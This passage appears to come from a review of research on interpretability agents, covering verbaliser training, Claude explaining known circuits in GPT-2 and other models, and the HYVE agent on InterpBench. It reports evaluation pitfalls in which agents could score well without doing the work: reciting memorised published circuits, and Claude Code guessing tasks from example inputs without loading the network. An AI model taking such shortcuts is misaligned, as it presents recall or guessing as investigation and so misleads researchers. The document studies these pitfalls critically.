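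All the test scores improved during the first 100 training steps. By step 500, the descriptions had become worse at revealing a book's period and the technique behind a maths answer, while the reconstruction score was still rising. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser may have replaced this information with details that are more useful for reconstruction. Other scores, including the one for finding a secret word, kept improving for most of training, so no single stopping point was best for every test.

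A second checker, a language model, rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Using it for the last 50 steps of training made the claims substantially more accurate, with little harm apart from lower sensitivity to artificially injected concepts. But using it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. The second checker can't verify claims about the model's reasoning, because it has only the text to compare them with.

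### Claude as an investigator

Algorithms such as ACDC find circuits but don't explain what the parts do. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave that job to Claude Opus 4.1, using six circuits that researchers had already explained:

| Task | Model | Components | Groups in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
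| Name completion | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 multilayer perceptrons | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

Claude investigated one component at a time, starting with 20 example prompts and initial measurements. In each round it interpreted the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and chose new experiments. It could look at where a head attended, read the head's output as a list of likely words, or replace that output with the head's output on another prompt. It could also write its own prompts. For example, to test whether a head in the name-completion circuit needed human names, it wrote a sentence about a company sending a proposal to a client.

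Afterwards, Claude grouped the components by function. GPT-5, as the judge, matched each of Claude's descriptions to one from the original study. Across all runs, Claude made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds for each component.

The researchers compared the investigator with a one-shot baseline, in which the same model received a standard set of results from ten prompts and described the component without choosing any experiments. Both systems often agreed with the original studies, but not consistently. The investigator ran thousands of experiments but had no consistent advantage over the baseline.

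One possible reason is that the published answers can be wrong or incomplete, so a careful investigator can lose marks for a correct answer. The original study had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but Claude's experiments didn't consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

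Memorization is a more serious problem. When the researchers asked Claude about the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, it listed the heads and their roles without running any experiments. Since the investigator's instructions identify each head by layer and number, the investigator could in principle recall the answer. It would then do little searching but still score well when its explanations are compared with published ones. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit.

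The transcripts showed few signs of this. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the original study's terminology. It also made mistakes about a circuit that it could recite. For the object-tracking task, Claude didn't recall the published circuit, but it could guess a similar algorithm without running any experiments.

### Adding noise to the evidence

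To find out whether Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results for name completion in GPT-2 small. They mixed each result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

The accuracy of both systems barely changed when α was below 0.7, but fell substantially above that. If Claude had ignored the evidence, its accuracy should have stayed about the same even at α = 1, where the results were entirely shuffled.

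The drop shows that Claude did not simply recite the circuit. The stability at lower noise levels is harder to interpret, because the real pattern may still have been visible. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the right word. At α = 0.7, that word keeps at least 27%, while shuffling might give another word 63%. The wrong word would stand out on a single prompt, but only the right word would stand out repeatedly over many prompts.

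Claude may also have combined memory with evidence. A model that remembers the circuit can match faint patterns to known roles, and still give wrong answers when the results clearly contradict what it remembers. The experiment therefore shows that the evidence affected Claude's answers, but not how well Claude would have done on an unfamiliar circuit.

### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that doesn't need published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should barely change the model's output. For each pair of heads, the researchers separately swapped the weights that control attention and those that control copying, and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

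distance = ½ (√JSD_attention + √JSD_copying)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. They averaged the results over 40 prompts and used the distances to score each way of grouping the heads. For a head with an average distance a to its own group and b to the nearest other group, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b). If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the score is 0.5, and swapping the two distances gives −0.5.

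| Task | Random groups | Expert groups | Investigator (mean) | One-shot (mean) | Correlation with expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

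The last column shows whether groupings with better swap scores also matched the expert groupings more closely. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.74 means the two measures ranked a pair of groupings the same way about 87% of the time. For name completion in Pythia-160M, they agreed only about 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

The swap score clearly separates sensible groupings from random ones, but it's less reliable for choosing between sensible ones. It measures only how Claude grouped the heads, so it can't detect a false description of a correct group. Two heads that hardly affect the output will also look interchangeable, even if they do different things. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to pick the best of several runs, but the search would then optimise the score, and the winning run would need a different test. On the acronym task, the best run of each system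 scored 0.30, well above the experts' 0.16.

### An agent that tests its own hypotheses

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided famous circuits by using 84 of InterpBench's planted circuits and leaving out name completion. The programs behind these circuits give the correct role of each of the 163 components. Avoiding famous circuits reduces the risk of recall but doesn't remove it, because InterpBench was public before the tested models came out.

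The agent HYVE observes a component, proposes a hypothesis, and writes code for an intervention to test it. It then decides whether the results support the hypothesis. If they don't, it tries again, with at most three attempts in total. If no hypothesis passes, it keeps the last one as a tentative answer. The same model does all of this. At the end, it assigns each component one of five role tags, describes what the component does, and infers the task that the whole circuit performs.

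Khan and colleagues also ran a version without the validation step, in which the first hypothesis became the answer. The table gives the result with validation first and without it second:

| Model | Correct role tags | Description quality (0–1) | Correct tasks | Code that ran (full version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% / 70% | 0.46 / 0.45 | 63% / 60% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% / 73% | 0.58 / 0.51 | 75% / 65% | 93% |
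| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% / 69% | 0.59 / 0.53 | 83% / 69% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% / 68% | 0.25 / 0.24 | 25% / 24% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components are tagged "mapper" and always choosing that tag would score 44%. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best model averaged only 0.59.

Validation noticeably helped Claude and Gemini. Gemini's 14-point gain corresponds to about 12 of the 84 tasks, whereas Qwen's one-point gain corresponds to about one task and could easily be due to chance. The two models that gained most were also the ones whose code usually ran. Human raters considered GPT-5.4's plans for testing hypotheses the soundest, but nearly half of its code failed, so many of the plans produced no evidence.

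Some of the gain may come from the extra time and information about the network that validation gives the agent, rather than from testing itself. Khan and colleagues didn't include a control that provided these without a test.

The tests were often weak. In a circuit that detects spam keywords, one component simply recognises the keywords, but an agent proposed that it combined information from earlier words. The agent planned to disable part of the component and see whether performance dropped. A drop would be expected under either explanation, so this test could easily lead to accepting the false one.

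### How much the checker's independence mattered

Using a different model as the judge seems to have made little difference. Haklay and colleagues had GPT-5 judge Claude's work, but an independent judge still rewards an agent for reciting a published circuit from memory if that circuit is the answer key. Khan and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges and kept the lower of their two scores. The broad ranking of the agents was the same under either judge alone, and the combined scores agreed well with human ratings. This suggests that a language model can judge reliably when it is given the correct answer. Neither study tested whether a second model would be better than HYVE at deciding if an experiment supports a hypothesis.

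Keeping the answers from the agent matters more in principle, but nobody has measured the effect by running the same agent on matched sets of familiar and unfamiliar circuits. Withholding the answers also doesn't force the agent to investigate. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of their tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without telling it how to proceed. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it never loaded the network and guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs. It still identified the task 76.7% of the time, as often as HYVE did with the same underlying model. HYVE did better on the roles of individual components, which are harder to guess from examples.

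Interventions on the network changed the conclusions most. In those tests, high-scoring neuron labels were often no better than chance at finding neurons that mattered. Interventions also reversed the ranking of two agents when Khan and colleagues tried HYVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. The researchers used targeted interventions to establish the roles of the circuit's ten components, some of which looked important but had little effect on the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly and two partly correctly. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the planted circuits, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong. It often described a component as important because the component's output pointed to the right answer.
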